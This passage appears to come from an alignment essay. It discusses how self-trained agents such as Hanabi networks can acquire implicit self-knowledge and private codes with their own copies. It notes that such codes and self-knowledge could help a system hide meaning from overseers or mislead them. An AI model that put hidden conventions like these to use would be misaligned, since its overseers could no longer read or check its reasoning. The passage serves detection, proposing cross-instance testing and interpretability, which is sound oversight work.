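Leaving descriptions of what a system is and how it works out of its data does not stop its weights from reflecting regularities in its own behaviour if training rewards it for fitting that behaviour. A Hanabi network trained by self-play receives no description of its own policy, yet its weights come to reflect how its copies give hints. This limits how far developers can keep a system ignorant of itself by withholding such descriptions.

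A model that learns from a fixed set of solved problems has no copy to coordinate with, and the Hanabi results give no reason to expect it to develop a private code. The risk would be greater if developers trained many instances of a model to divide up a proof, or rewarded one model for long solutions in which it relies on its own earlier notes. The notes might then come to mean more to the model than to other readers, like the pill bottle that Kate tips over as a sign to herself.

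The information stored in the weights may also be very narrow. A code for red hints contains nothing about who trains the network, how people judge its work, or even that it is a network. Those facts would help a system mislead its overseers, but an agent could have an elaborate private code without any of them.

Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that a system could acquire models of people implicitly. It could acquire information about itself in the same way. Testing separately trained instances together would take little extra work and could reveal private conventions, though it would miss any that separate runs share. To detect those, developers would have to measure how much the instances learn from one another's messages beyond the literal content, or examine the networks directly, which Hubinger's proposal already requires.
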